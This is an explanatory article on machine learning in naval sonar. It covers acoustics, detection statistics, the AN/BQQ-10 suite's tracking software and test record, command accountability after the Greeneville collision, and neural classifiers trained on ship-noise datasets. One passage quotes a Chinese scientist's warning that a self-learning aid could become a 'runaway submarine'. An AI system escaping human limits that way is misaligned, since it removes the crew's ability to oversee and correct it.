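# Machine learning in naval sonar: reliability in combat and the division of command authority

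## How sonar works and who decides what to do about a contact

Sonar, short for sound navigation and ranging, is the use of sound to find and identify things under water. Navies rely on it because sea water absorbs light and radio waves within a short distance, while sound can travel for hundreds of kilometres. Warships carry sonar in the hull or tow it on a cable, and aircraft drop sonobuoys, which are expendable floating sonars that radio back the sounds they detect. Navies use sonar mostly to find submarines and mines.

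Sonar equipment collects sound and turns it into pictures. Sailors study the pictures and listen on headphones, and a captain decides whether to ignore what they have found, follow it, avoid it or fire on it. Navies are now adding machine learning, which is software that derives its rules from examples rather than from a programmer, to several of these steps. Outsiders cannot easily judge how reliable it is in combat, because navies classify most of the performance figures and manufacturers supply many of the rest. A separate problem is who should answer for a decision that the software influenced. This problem predates machine learning, because captains have depended on uncertain, machine-processed evidence for as long as there has been sonar.

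### Listening and pinging

Passive sonar detects the sound a vessel makes, without transmitting. Active sonar sends out a pulse of sound and detects the echo. The echo's direction gives the target's bearing and its delay gives the distance, according to *How is sound used to find submarines?*, a page from DOSITS, an educational website on ocean acoustics. But the pulse also reveals the sender's presence. For that reason, the US Navy submariner Pfau calls passive sonar the method of choice for submarines in *A Roadmap to Successful Sonar AI*.

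A crew that stays silent and only listens gets a contact's bearing and little else. In *Go Deeper, Go Deeper*, a study of mostly novice crews in a simulated control room, Roberts, Stanton and Fay taught participants that bearing was the only definite information they would get. Speed had to be estimated from the character of the sound.

Sonar finds a contact's bearing with an array of underwater microphones called hydrophones. Sound from one side reaches some hydrophones before others. A processor delays each signal by a different amount, so that sound from one chosen direction adds up while sound from elsewhere tends to cancel. Repeating this with many sets of delays forms many narrow beams at once. *Introduction to Naval Weapons Engineering*, a course text hosted by the Federation of American Scientists, gives about 5 degrees as a common beam width. A long array towed behind the ship forms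 narrower beams and picks up lower frequencies, but a straight line of hydrophones can't distinguish left from right. The ship can resolve this by turning. If a ship steering 045 degrees detects a sound 30 degrees off the bow, the true bearing is either 015 or 075. If it then turns to 135 and detects the sound 60 degrees off the bow, the bearing is either 075 or 195, so it must be 075.

Sound also bends as it travels through the sea, because its speed varies. The speed is about 1,500 metres per second, give or take a few per cent, and this variation matters a good deal in anti-submarine warfare. *An Introduction to the Sonar Equations with Applications* (Coppens and Sanders, 1976), a text for the US Naval Postgraduate School, gives a working formula for it. In cold water, each degree Celsius adds about 4.6 metres per second. Each extra part per thousand of salt adds a little over 1, and each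 hundred metres of depth adds about 1.7. When one edge of a wavefront travels faster than the other, the wavefront turns, so the sound always bends toward the water where it travels more slowly.

Wind and waves mix the top of the sea into a layer of nearly even temperature. Because only the pressure changes with depth in this layer, sound travels slightly faster further down, bends back toward the surface and stays trapped. Below the layer, the water cools quickly and sound bends down. This leaves a shadow zone between the two paths, so a submarine under the layer can be very hard to hear from a hull-mounted sonar above it. Some sound still reaches the shadow zone. Measurements at 530 hertz that Coppens and Sanders reproduce show appreciable sound where the ray diagrams predict almost none. Deeper still, the temperature levels off, and the increasing pressure makes the rays curve upward again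 and converge near the surface in a convergence zone. In the North Pacific, the first convergence zone forms about 43 km from the source when the surface is at 10 °C and about 63 km when it is at 27 °C. A crew may therefore hear a ship at 50 km and miss an equally loud one at 20 km.

The operator works mostly from a visual display. The broadband display plots bearing across the screen and time down it, with the newest line at the top, and a noisy ship leaves a trace. The trace is vertical if the ship's bearing is steady and slants if the ship is moving across the line of sight. FAS points out that a display covering only a few minutes suits close contacts, whose bearings change fast, while faint, distant contacts are easier to see on one covering a longer period.

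The second picture plots the frequencies of the sound from one bearing against time. Engines, pumps and generators turn at fixed rates, so they appear as steady lines, which shift sideways when the vessel's motion toward or away from the listener changes (the Doppler shift). Headphones remain useful for short noises that neither plot shows well. Aaron Amick, a retired US Navy sonarman writing in The War Zone's *How Submarine Sonarmen Tirelessly Hunt For Enemies They Can’t Even See*, gives the example of a sharp metallic sound, which does not occur naturally in the sea.

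### The sonar equation

Whether a vessel appears on those screens at all depends on a short sum. For passive sonar, detection requires that

SL − TL − (NL − AG) ≥ DT

Every term is in decibels (dB), a logarithmic scale on which 10 dB is a tenfold change in power and 3 dB is roughly a doubling.

- SL, the source level, is the loudness of the target one metre away from it.
- TL, the transmission loss, is how much the sound weakens on its way to the receiver, through spreading, absorption and scattering.
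- NL, the noise level, is the background at the receiver within the band of frequencies it listens to: waves, rain, shipping, animals and the listener's own machinery.
- AG, the array gain, is the noise that a directional array shuts out. At 20 dB the array admits only 1% of the noise energy around it.
- DT, the detection threshold, is the margin by which signal must exceed the remaining noise for a stated chance of detection at a stated risk of false alarm.

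In an example with invented round numbers, a source level of 120 dB, noise of 70 dB, array gain of 20 dB and a threshold of 5 dB allow a transmission loss of 120 − 70 + 20 − 5 = 65 dB. If the sound spreads evenly in all directions and absorption is negligible, the loss at a range of r metres is 20 log r, so 65 dB corresponds to about 1,780 metres. A little more wind or a passing freighter could add 3 dB of noise. That would reduce the allowable loss to 62 dB and the range to about 1,260 metres, halving the area of sea under watch.

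Sound spreads much less evenly in real water. Coppens and Sanders calculate the range at which a hydrophone array could detect a conventional submarine running at 4 knots near the surface, with both in the same 100-metre layer. The sound can lose 78 dB on the way and still be detected. Because the layer traps the sound, the range is 17 km, about twice what even spreading would give. Without the array's 20 dB gain, the range falls to 800 metres.

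Software can improve only the last two terms, by forming better beams or by recognising a weaker signal in the same noise, because it cannot make the target louder or the sea quieter. Another of their examples shows how much filtering can help. A submarine 40 km away emits a single tone, and a receiver with a filter 100 hertz wide needs 6 seconds of sound to reach an even chance of detection with a false alarm probability of one in 10,000. With a filter 7 hertz wide, it needs less than half a second. In the invented case above, an algorithm that lowered the threshold by 3 dB would fully offset the extra noise.

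In active sonar, sound travels to the target and back, and the target reflects only part of it. DOSITS's *SONAR Equation* therefore subtracts the transmission loss (TL) twice and adds a target strength (TS) for the share reflected: SL − 2TL + TS − (NL − AG). A more powerful pulse does not always help, because it also strengthens reverberation, the echoes from the water, surface and seabed, which can mask the target's echo.

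### From first detection to firing

A contact is something that a sensor has detected but nobody has yet identified with certainty. Detection is already largely automatic. Software compares the energy in each beam with a threshold, marks what exceeds it, and in modern submarines stores a track before an operator requests one. Amick's operators then check every mark and keep searching by eye and ear for what the software has missed, for up to six hours at a stretch. A sonar supervisor stands behind them as a second check. Operators spend most of a watch on things that turn out to be nothing. Vaccaro (2021), in *Emerging Undersea Signal Processing Challenges for Future Navy Systems*, a US Office of Naval Research briefing, attributes the workload to clutter rather than to targets.

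Classification is deciding what kind of thing a contact is, such as a submarine, a trawler or a whale. According to Amick, the operator forms a first impression on hearing the sound, then spends 30 to 45 seconds working out the engine, the pumps and the arrangement of the propeller blades, which confirms or overturns that impression. Software can compare the same features with stored examples and propose a class, and this is the most obvious use for neural networks. The sonar team still decides which class to report.

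The next step is target motion analysis, which estimates a contact's range, course and speed from a series of bearings. As long as both vessels hold course and speed, a contact twice as far away and moving twice as fast relative to the listener produces exactly the same bearings, so a single straight run, or leg, fits an infinite number of answers. The listener can narrow them down by turning, after which a near contact's bearing shifts more than a distant one's, though with a towed array the process takes tens of minutes, according to Acoustics Today (2019). Alternatively, someone can guess the target's speed. The Naval Submarine League's *The Short-Range Encounter Problem* estimates that a guess that is right to within 2 knots fixes the target's course to within about 10 degrees and its range to within 15%.

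Algorithms now do this arithmetic quickly, but they still rely on a guess, which can have fatal consequences. On 9 February 2001, the submarine USS Greeneville surfaced at speed beneath the Ehime Maru, a Japanese fishing vessel with high school students aboard, and sank her off Hawaii, killing nine people. The NTSB, the US agency that investigates transport accidents, reconstructed the tracking. Sonar picked up the Ehime Maru 71 minutes before the collision, at about 20 nautical miles. The fire control technician, who ran the motion analysis, entered his customary first guess of a vessel heading straight for him at 8,000 to 10,000 yards, then adjusted knobs until the computer's bearings matched the real ones. About 25 minutes later, he changed the solution to a ship moving away, although the Ehime Maru was approaching.

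The sonar supervisor told the captain that the contacts were distant, a judgement based partly on their slowly changing bearings. The technician told investigators that he took a slow change of bearing as a sign that a vessel was approaching. Each reading is reasonable on its own, because a distant ship and a ship on a collision course both show a nearly steady bearing. Further turns by the submarine would have helped to distinguish the two cases, but the officer directing its movements ordered none for that purpose before the visitors aboard came to watch its high-speed manoeuvres.

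In its summary, the NTSB's *Collision between the U.S. Navy Submarine USS Greeneville and Japanese Motor Vessel* lists poor communication among the senior members of the team first among the causes, along with the captain's order to surface. According to the Navy's endorsement of its inquiry, published by the Honolulu Star-Bulletin (2001), the court wanted the technician disciplined for failing to report a closing contact inside 4,000 yards. This suggests that the fire control system held better information than the captain had, and that this information never reached him.

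Sonar information passes through several people before it reaches the captain. In the British simulator work that *Investigating Temporal Implications of Information Transition* builds on, the sonar controller passed bearings and classifications to an operations officer, who passed them to the motion analysts. The link between the sonar controller and the operations officer became a bottleneck. On Amick's submarines, the sonar supervisor also calculates his own solution from the raw sound to check the one in the fire control computer. Software can fuse the tracks on one plot and rank them, but the approach officer, usually the captain, decides whether to attack. That officer must also comply with the rules of engagement, a state's orders on when its forces may use force. Under the naval rule of command accountability, the captain is responsible for the result, whether the advice came from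 people or software.

Captains do not simply accept what the computer shows. An essay on practice firings of the Mark 48 torpedo, in the archive of the Naval Submarine League, describes approach officers who fired too late because they kept asking for "one more leg" when they already knew that the target was in range. They also consistently thought the target was closer than it was. The Greeneville's crew made the opposite mistake and thought a ship was farther away than it was. The difference is probably due to what the crews expected, since the exercise crews were waiting for an enemy and the Greeneville's crew for ordinary traffic. The essay recommends treating a computed solution with suspicion and knowing what the sensor measured, how long ago and how precisely.

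PBS's *Control room* explains that before firing a torpedo, a crew needs the target's range, course and speed, and must check the area for neutral vessels. Software calculates the weapon's settings, and a person gives the order to fire. Computers then guide the torpedo, which needs no help unless it malfunctions. Crews that could still steer it tended to interfere anyway. In the Mark 48 firings, they steered too soon and too far, mostly because they were anxious that the torpedo had not yet detected anything.

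### How a neural network learns to classify a sound

A neural network is a long calculation with many adjustable numbers, called weights. For sonar, the input is usually a version of the frequency-against-time picture, stored as a grid of loudness values. The first layer multiplies those values by weights, adds up the products and passes each total through a simple function that, for instance, turns negative totals into zero. The next layer does the same with the first layer's results, and so on. The last layer produces one score for each class, such as trawler, merchant ship or submarine, and a final step scales the scores so that they add up to 1.

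At first the network's weights are random, and so are its answers. A form of training called supervised learning corrects the weights using recordings that someone has already labelled with the right class. The computer runs a recording through the network and calculates a penalty, commonly the negative logarithm of the score that the right class received. A score of 0.9 gives a penalty of about 0.1, and a score of 0.1 gives 2.3. The computer then uses calculus to find the direction in which a small change to each weight would reduce the penalty, and moves each weight a little that way. Over many thousands or millions of repetitions, the early layers usually come to respond to simple patterns, such as a steady line at one frequency, and the later layers to combinations of them, without anyone writing a rule that a certain spacing of lines means a certain propeller.

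Engineers then test the network on recordings kept out of training, because a network with enough weights can memorise its training examples. The results are informative about performance at sea only if those recordings resemble what the ship's sonar will pick up. A difference between the two is called distribution shift.

The method also learns any errors in the labels. Pfau cites a finding that about 6% of the pictures in ImageNet, a standard collection for training image classifiers, were mislabeled, and ship noise is far harder to label than photographs. A navy may have only a few minutes of sound from an adversary's newest vessel. Vaccaro likewise said that recordings of the most important targets are the rarest. Because the scores must add up to 1, a network trained only on trawlers, merchant ships and submarines will divide its scores among those three even when the sound comes from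 a whale. Some designs, such as Bayesian neural networks, also estimate their own uncertainty, which may alert the operator that the sound is unfamiliar.

### Hits, false alarms and rare targets

Two numbers describe how a detector performs, whether it is a person or a program. The hit rate is the share of real targets that it reports. The false alarm rate is the share of non-targets that it reports as targets. Either number means little without the other, since a detector that reports everything has a hit rate of 100%.

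Coppens and Sanders draw two overlapping bell curves, one for the strength of noise alone and one for noise with a signal in it. The detector reports a target whenever the strength passes a threshold. Lowering the threshold detects more targets but also causes more false alarms. The distance between the peaks stays the same. Measured in standard deviations, the usual measure of a curve's width, this distance is what psychologists call sensitivity, or d′ ("d-prime"). It expresses how well a detector separates targets from non-targets, wherever the threshold is set. In the standard case of two equal bell curves, d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false alarm rate), where z converts a percentage into a number of standard deviations from the middle of the curve. A hit rate of 95% with a false alarm rate of 1% gives 1.64 + 2.33, or about 4, which is very good.

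A detector that reports 95% of submarines and 1% of other contacts may still not be good enough. Suppose a sonar meets 1,000 contacts and one of them is a submarine. The detector will probably report the submarine, but it will also report about 10 of the other contacts, so only about 9% of its alarms will be real. The table compares different detectors when submarines are equally rare. All figures are illustrative.

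| Hit rate | False alarm rate | Expected real alarms | Expected false alarms | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 1% | 0.95 | 10 | 9% |
| 100% | 1% | 1 | 10 | 9% |
| 81% | 0.1% | 0.81 | 1 | 45% |
| 95% | 0.1% | 0.95 | 1 | 49% |

A perfect hit rate would make almost no difference to the share of alarms that are false. Lowering the false-alarm rate would reduce that share, but if engineers do this only by raising the original detector's threshold, its d′ stays at about 4 and it misses nearly one submarine in five. Keeping the 95% hit rate as well requires a better detector, with a d′ of about 4.7, and even then half the alarms are false. Overall accuracy is not a useful measure either, because a program that never reported a submarine would classify 999 of every 1,000 contacts correctly.

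False alarms add up because a sonar keeps repeating its comparison. Coppens and Sanders give the example of ten filters, each producing one reading a second, with a 1% chance of a false alarm per reading. That averages one false alarm every ten seconds, or more than 2,000 in a six-hour watch.

A second look helps if it is independent of the first. If another test with the same 95% detection rate and 1% false-alarm rate also reports a submarine, the chance that one is there rises from 9% to about 90%. This is a good reason to use Amick's two-pass classification and to have a supervisor work from the raw sound. It gives little support for running two similar networks on the same recording, since if one mistakes a trawler for a submarine, the other quite likely will too.

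### Four degrees of automation

How much damage a false alarm can do depends on what the software is allowed to do next. With advice, the software only reports or recommends, as when it marks a contact on a sonar screen, and a person has to carry out any action. In action with human approval, the software prepares a step and waits, as when a system loads a firing solution and holds it until an officer confirms. In action under human supervision, the software goes ahead unless somebody stops it. Automatic trackers already work this way, following a contact until an operator notices that they have drifted onto the wrong one. In action without an operator, nobody can intervene, because there is no communications link or no time.

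The degree of autonomy applies to each function rather than to the whole ship, so one submarine can have functions at all four degrees. A function's degree can also change within minutes. A wire-guided torpedo runs under human supervision, but if the wire breaks, the torpedo continues without an operator.

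## Automated tracking in submarine control rooms

Every US Navy submarine uses the same sonar suite, the AN/BQQ-10. Its software turns the signals from the hydrophones into displays and helps operators detect and follow contacts. It then sends data on these contacts to a separate combat control system, the AN/BYG-1, which refines estimates of their position and speed. The suite is a useful case because the Pentagon's Director of Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E), who judges whether weapons work in realistic conditions, has published findings on it over many years.

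### Commercial computers and regular updates

The Navy kept the submarines' existing sensors and replaced the central processors with commercial off-the-shelf (COTS) computers, according to *Acoustic Rapid COTS Insertion AN/BQQ-10(V) Sonar System*, a chapter in DOT&E's report for fiscal 2003. The programme began on improved Los Angeles-class submarines and expanded to more than 60 vessels.

A new software version, called an Advanced Processing Build (APB), normally appears every two years and is numbered by year, so APB-13 is the 2013 version. Each one fixes bugs, addresses comments from crews and adds algorithms from industry and universities, as Khoury, Clutter and Lillard (2015) explain in *Assessing Submarine Sonar Performance Using Statistically Designed Tests*. New hardware follows its own staggered cycle, and each generation usually runs two software versions. Budget cuts in 2013 disrupted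 this schedule, and only submarines with the 2014 hardware received APB-13.

The schedule leaves little time for testing. The Navy finished testing APB-09 early in fiscal 2012, too late for the results to influence APB-11. In its fiscal 2015 report, DOT&E warned that the fleet takes on extra risk because most operational testing ends after submarines have deployed with the new version.

Operators need the automation because the sonar produces far more data than their screens can show at once. A Virginia-class submarine searches for other submarines with six arrays, each covering all bearings, several vertical angles and a range of frequencies.

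### How the trackers follow a contact

The automation starts after front-end processing, which forms the beams and produces the displays. Trackers then follow each patch of sound energy over time. In an April 2026 research solicitation, reproduced in HigherGov's *Leveraging Machine Learning for Advanced Passive Sonar Tracking*, the Navy lists Kalman filters, particle filters and probabilistic multi-hypothesis trackers as typical. The solicitation describes passive sonar in general and does not name the AN/BQQ-10.

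A Kalman filter alternates between predicting and correcting. Suppose it uses its estimates of a contact's bearing and the bearing's rate of change to predict that the next peak of sound will be at 42 degrees, with a standard deviation of 2 degrees. The sonar then measures the peak at 45 degrees, with a standard deviation of 1 degree. The filter squares the standard deviations to get 4 and 1, and moves its estimate 4/(4 + 1), or 80%, of the way toward the measurement. The new estimate is 44.4 degrees, with a standard deviation of about 0.9 degrees. The filter also corrects its estimate of the rate of change, then predicts again.

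The tracking filter needs very little computing and works well as long as the contact moves roughly as the engineers assumed. If the contact turns sharply, the filter's estimate lags behind. If a louder ship crosses the same bearing, the filter may start following that ship instead.

A particle filter replaces the single estimate with thousands of hypothetical contacts, called particles, each with its own range, course and speed. At every step, the software moves each particle along its course with a little random variation and scores how well it fits the newly measured bearing. It then draws a new set, in which high-scoring particles tend to appear several times and low-scoring ones tend to disappear. This suits target motion analysis because the particles can remain spread over every combination of range and speed that fits the bearings until the submarine turns, and then concentrate around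 the combination that still fits. The method needs much more computing than a Kalman filter and can fail if no particle is close to the truth.

Either filter must also determine which peak belongs to which contact. Suppose contact A should be at 90 degrees and contact B at 93, and the sonar measures peaks at 91 and 92. A multi-hypothesis tracker postpones the choice by keeping two versions, one with A at 91 and one with A at 92, and drops whichever later requires an implausible movement. Ten such ambiguities in a row would produce 1,024 versions, so the software must discard unlikely ones as it goes.

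The probabilistic variant avoids this growth by dividing each peak among the contacts. If both predictions have a standard deviation of 1 degree and the contacts are otherwise equally likely, the peak at 91 degrees counts about 82% toward A and 18% toward B. The software repeats the calculation over a batch of recent measurements until the shares settle. It may still confuse two contacts that stay on nearly the same bearing for a long time.

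### What the Navy wants from machine learning

In their standard form, these trackers follow rules about motion and noise that engineers wrote, and do not learn from examples. In the solicitation, the Navy complains that its current trackers often make too little use of machine learning. It lists no specific failures, but the targets it sets show where it wants improvement.

| Task | Measure | Minimum improvement | Goal |
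|---|---|---|---|
| Tracking | Hold time ratio | 10% | 20% |
| Tracking | Time to detect | 10% | 20% |
| Classification | Probability of correct classification | 10% | 15% |
| Classification | Probability of false alerts | 10% | 15% |
| Combining tracks from several sensors | Probability of correct association | 15% | 20% |
| Locating the contact | Area of uncertainty | 15% | 20% |

The hold time ratio is presumably the share of a contact's time within detection range during which the tracker holds it. Neural classifiers trained on ship noise would address only the two classification targets.

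The Navy publishes no starting values, so outsiders can't tell how good the trackers are now. It's also unclear whether a 10% improvement would raise a 60% success rate to 66% or 70%. The target for false alarms is modest either way. In the earlier example of one submarine among 1,000 contacts, 15% fewer false alarms would raise the share of alarms that are real from about 9% to about 10%.

The Navy also wants to reduce the work of maintaining and promoting tracks, which implies that operators still do much of this by hand. Contractors who reach the second phase will test their algorithms in simulation, on data from a Navy sonar. The Navy expects that work to become classified, so the public may never learn whether the contractors met the targets.

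### Searching the same recordings with old and new software

The Navy usually tests a new version at sea by having two submarines search for each other in an assigned area. It never compares two versions in the same event, and the water and the target differ between events, so improvements are hard to measure. Khoury and colleagues, who supported DOT&E from the Institute for Defense Analyses, report that about a decade of these tests never showed a statistically significant improvement.

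They proposed a larger laboratory test. US submarines can record the raw voltage from each hydrophone before any processing, so a laboratory can replay the same encounter through any software version. A sailor from the fleet sat at a mock-up of the console, watched the replay and declared when he had detected the submarine. The test measured the median time from when the signal became available for display to when the sailor detected it.

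The test compared APB-09 with APB-11 in 120 runs, each with one operator and one recording. The Navy was more interested in APB-11, the newer version, so 72 runs used it and 48 used APB-09. The recordings included nuclear and diesel submarines, loud and quiet targets, and two types of array. Each operator reviewed up to six recordings, one of which contained no submarine, to check for false alarms.

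Operators using APB-11 had a median detection time 46% shorter than those using APB-09. The published 80% confidence interval corresponds to a reduction of about 30% to 58%. More experienced operators were also faster, by about 7% for each step on a 20-step proficiency scale, so the new software shortened detection time roughly as much as eight steps of experience. Khoury and colleagues found no sign that the improvement depended on the target or the array.

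Some operators had not detected the submarine when the recording ended. The analysis assumes that they would have detected it eventually, and treats the length of the recording as the shortest time they could have taken. This method is standard, but it counts a missed submarine as a slow detection, and at sea a submarine that nobody detects in time may fire first. The article does not give the total number of misses.

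The article also gives no results for the recordings without a submarine. An operator who becomes more willing to report a target will detect real ones sooner and raise more false alarms, with no change in sensitivity (d′). The improvement may well be real, since new algorithms can make a faint signal easier to see, but detection times alone can't rule out that operators simply became more willing to report targets. The article gives these times in arbitrary units, so readers can't tell whether the software saved seconds or many minutes.

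The Navy repeated the comparison in December 2016 with APB-11 and APB-13, using 60 recordings of foreign submarines and 20 fleet operators. DOT&E's *Acoustic Rapid Commercial Off-the-Shelf Insertion (A-RCI) for AN/BQQ-10(V) Sonar*, from fiscal 2017, reports faster detection and classification with APB-13. DOT&E could not quantify the operational benefit, because neither submarine in a recording can respond to what the operator finds. In four days of trials off southern California, APB-13 performed no worse than APB-11 had in its own trials, but the waters were too different for a confident comparison.

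### Modern submarines and crowded waters

DOT&E's findings on APB-11 were much less favourable than the laboratory result. In November 2015, the office concluded that APB-11's passive sonar was effective against older submarine classes in some environments, but not against modern threats. Operators performed better than before, but DOT&E did not change its overall assessment of the suite.

These findings are compatible because the laboratory test measured how long an operator took to notice a signal that was already available for display. If a quiet submarine's signal becomes available only at short range, an operator who notices it in half the time may still be too late. DOT&E has repeatedly recommended replacing this measure with one that better reflects the mission and has asked the Navy to focus on earlier detection at longer range. DOT&E reported that an earlier version, APB-03, did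 better than the APB-00 baseline in some respects but also fell short against diesel submarines, failing to meet its requirements in tests that ended in September 2006.

The suite has also performed poorly when many ships are nearby, because their bearings cross and trackers can easily confuse one contact with another. The table shows DOT&E's public findings for successive versions.

| Version | Against submarines | In crowded waters |
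|---|---|---|
| APB-09 (November 2012) | Unchanged from earlier versions | Not effective |
| APB-11 (November 2015) | Effective against older classes in some environments; not against modern threats | Not effective, though better with a newer hull array |
| APB-13 (June 2018) | Effective against "moderately quiet" nuclear and diesel submarines | Not evaluated |
| APB-15 (status in late 2018) | Tests under way | Two-day test completed; analysis unfinished |
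| APB-17 and APB-19 (fiscal 2022) | Too little data | Test of APB-19 cancelled |

The Navy cancelled the crowded-water test of APB-13 three times in 2017, because of bad weather, maintenance and more urgent work for the submarine. In 2018, it lost its chance to test APB-15 against an advanced diesel submarine when the target became unavailable, according to DOT&E. Evidence is therefore scarcest for the situations where better automation would help most.

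The June 2018 verdict on APB-13 appears to be the latest public judgement of how well the suite works. DOT&E publishes only summaries and puts the details in classified reports. It planned to report on APB-15 in fiscal 2019, but its *FY 2019 Annual Report* has no chapter on the suite. The public edition of its *FY 2021 Annual Report* has none either; DOT&E also produced a restricted edition for readers with government access. According to Breaking Defense's *Pentagon’s annual weapon test report reverses classification, details major program challenges* (2023), members of Congress objected that the office was removing information it used to publish, and it reversed the change the following year.

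The suite reappeared in that next report. DOT&E's *Acoustic Rapid Commercial-off-the-Shelf Insertion (A-RCI)* records that APB-17 had by then been on submarines since August 2019 and APB-19 since November 2020, and that the office still lacked the data for even a preliminary assessment of either. Poor connections between two Navy sites had stalled a laboratory test. The annual reports for fiscal 2023, 2024 and 2025, the last published in March 2026, again have no chapter on the suite. The Navy may have tested it since and kept the results classified.

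### From the sonar screen to the captain

A correct track is of little use until the people directing the submarine know about it. An operator has to notice the contact and give it a name, such as "sonar zero one", before a report can pass from the sonar controller to the operations officer and then to the motion analysts. The analysts produce the plot that the captain or the officer of the watch uses.

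In *Investigating Temporal Implications of Information Transition in Submarine Command Teams*, Pope, Roberts and Stanton timed these steps in a simulator based on a Royal Navy submarine. Four teams of eight newly trained volunteers had to bring the submarine safely to periscope depth. In the harder version, the submarine was damaged, had 13 contacts around it and had to come up as quickly as possible.

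The number of contacts reported fell at each step. In the harder version, each team's operators named an average of 15.5 contacts, counting bow-array and hull-array contacts separately. They told the controller about 8.5 of these. The controller told the operations officer about 4, more than half of them read from the controller's own screen. The operations officer passed on 0.5, or two reports across all four teams, after an average delay of almost 14 minutes.

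The analysts did not have to wait for these reports, because the computer sent them the bearings directly. They could therefore start work on a contact before the officers who were supposed to set their priorities knew about it. They could duplicate each other's work or spend time on a harmless trawler without the operations officer knowing. Operators under pressure also seemed to favour the bow array and neglect the hull array, so they could miss a contact that appeared only on the hull array.

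Pope and colleagues acknowledge that some of the lost reports may have been sensibly filtered out, since an officer doesn't need to hear about everything. They ran no statistical tests because they had only four teams, with very large differences between them. The volunteers' inexperience is less of a problem than it seems, because in the related tracking study by Roberts and colleagues, the one team of serving submariners among the ten had results in the same direction as the novices'.

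If these delays also occur at sea, a better tracker would speed up the part of the process that is already fast and could widen the gap between what the computer has tracked and what the officers know. Tracking errors would also spread quickly, because a track that had drifted onto the wrong ship would reach the analysts' screens without anyone having confirmed it.

### A reported decision aid for Chinese commanders

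Chinese researchers have described software that would go further and advise the commander directly. In 2018, a senior scientist who asked not to be named told the South China Morning Post (*China’s plan to use artificial intelligence to boost the thinking skills*) about a project to add such software to the computers of nuclear submarines. It would use a convolutional neural network, a type first developed mainly for images, and draw on the submarine's sensors, China's ocean observation networks and exchanges with the crew.

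The aid would estimate how temperature and salt were affecting the sonar, flag threats, and assess the risks and benefits of manoeuvres, including some that the captain had not considered. All of this is advice, the lowest of the four degrees of automation. The scientist said that the navy had no plans to reduce crews and wanted a person at every critical post. The navy's main demand was that the system not fail in combat. It also had to be simple and small enough to work with the existing computers.

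Almost none of this can be checked. The article relies on one anonymous source and names no system, submarine or date of entry into service. It includes the claim that the aid could recognise threats faster and more accurately than human operators, but no test results. It also quotes an American warning that such aids could give an opponent's captains a "cognitive advantage", but the warning comes from the head of a company that supplies the US Navy's undersea programmes and wanted the Navy to invest in the same technology.

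Two Chinese scientists disagreed about the danger. Zhu Min of the Institute of Acoustics warned that a system left to learn without limits could produce a "runaway submarine" with nuclear weapons aboard. Deng Zhidong, a computer scientist at Tsinghua University, compared the aid to self-driving features in cars, which the driver can switch off at any time. A captain could switch off a system that only gives advice, but would first have to realise that the advice was wrong. To do so, the crew would need its own understanding of the contacts around the submarine.

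## Neural networks trained on recordings of ship noise

Researchers have published many neural networks that identify a vessel's type from its noise. Navies keep the results from their own recordings secret, so the public evidence comes mostly from merchant ships, ferries and fishing boats. Published accuracies range from under 40% to over 99%, and much of this spread comes from differences in how researchers chose their test recordings.

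### Two collections of ship noise

Most studies use one of two collections for training and testing. ShipsEar, which a Spanish team published in 2016, contains 90 recordings made near the port of Vigo, about three hours in total. The hydrophones were in shallow water and picked up harbour noise as well. The collection covers 11 types of vessel, including passenger ships, trawlers, dredgers and sailing boats, but some types have only four or five recordings. Researchers therefore tend to merge the types into four groups and add background noise as a fifth class.

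DeepShip, a dataset from 2021, holds 47 hours of sound from 265 ships, recorded in the Strait of Georgia, near Vancouver, between May 2016 and October 2018. The ships were 133 tankers, 69 cargo ships, 46 passenger ships and only 17 tugs, according to *UniqueShip* (Hashemi, Stout and colleagues, 2026). The hydrophones belong to Ocean Networks Canada, an undersea observatory. The labels come from AIS, the radio system on which ships broadcast their identity, type and position. If AIS showed a single ship within 2 km of the hydrophone, the recording was labelled with that ship's type.

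Neither collection includes an enemy submarine, so a network trained on them has no output class for one. A submerged submarine does not broadcast AIS, so researchers cannot label its recordings that way. The ships in DeepShip are also close and loud. If sound spreads evenly in all directions, a vessel's noise arrives 20 dB weaker from 20 km than from 2 km, and a modern submarine is far quieter than a tanker.

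Newer collections are much bigger but have the same gap. Cao, Zhang and Zhang (2026) gathered 4,521 hours of sound from six stations off British Columbia for *ONCship*. Of the 1.1 million ten-second clips with a ship type, only 3,834 (less than 11 hours) are labelled "Military", and these come from vessels that were broadcasting AIS at the time. Hashemi and colleagues collected noise from 4,218 vessels, also identified by AIS, with funding from DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency.

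In *Angle-distance decomposition based on deep learning for active sonar detection*, Zhang, Zhang and Yang (2025) attribute the general shortage of underwater data to cost, slow collection and security. Open recordings of active sonar are even scarcer. A navy has its own recordings of foreign submarines, like the 60 that the US Navy used to compare APB-11 with APB-13, but few of the newest submarines.

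### From a recording to a set of scores

Hashemi and colleagues store the sound as 20,000 measurements a second and cut it into five-second clips, so each clip is a list of 100,000 numbers. Their software takes the first 512 numbers, which cover about 26 milliseconds, and calculates how much energy they contain at each of 257 frequencies between 0 and 10,000 hertz. These values form the first column of a grid. The software then moves forward 256 numbers to calculate the next column, and repeats this until the end of the clip. The finished grid, called a spectrogram, has 257 rows and about 390 columns, with the loudness in decibels in each cell. It is a short version of the frequency display that sonar operators use.

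Many researchers then merge the rows into mel bands, which are narrow at low frequencies and wide at high ones, roughly like human hearing. Hashemi and colleagues tested three networks on ships that were not in the training data, and mel bands raised each network's accuracy by three to four percentage points. This is probably because much of a ship's distinctive machinery noise is at low frequencies.

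The length of a spectrogram's time window limits what a network can learn from it. A window of 26 milliseconds cannot separate two steady tones less than about 39 hertz apart, and the tones from a shaft and propeller are often closer than that. A longer window separates them but blurs short sounds. Tyagi (2026), in *Open-Set Vessel Re-Identification from Underwater Ship-Radiated Noise*, avoided this choice by training a network on the raw sound instead of a spectrogram. The network learned its own filters, with lengths from 16 milliseconds to about one second. After training, one of the longest filters responded most strongly at about 15 hertz, which is a plausible rate for a turning shaft.

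From the spectrogram, the network calculates a raw score for each class. A function called softmax then turns the raw scores *s* into shares *p* that add up to 1:

p(class) = e^s(class) ÷ the sum of e^s over all classes

Suppose the raw scores are 2.0 for a cargo ship, 1.5 for a tanker, 0.5 for a passenger ship and −1.0 for a tug. Raising e (about 2.718) to each score gives 7.39, 4.48, 1.65 and 0.37, which add up to 13.89. Dividing each by this total gives shares of 53%, 32%, 12% and 3%, so the software reports a cargo ship.

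### Convolutional networks, transformers and pretrained models

A convolutional network slides small grids of weights, often 3 by 3, across the spectrogram. Because it uses the same weights everywhere, it can find a pattern such as a steady tone at any moment in the clip. Later layers combine patterns from a wider area.

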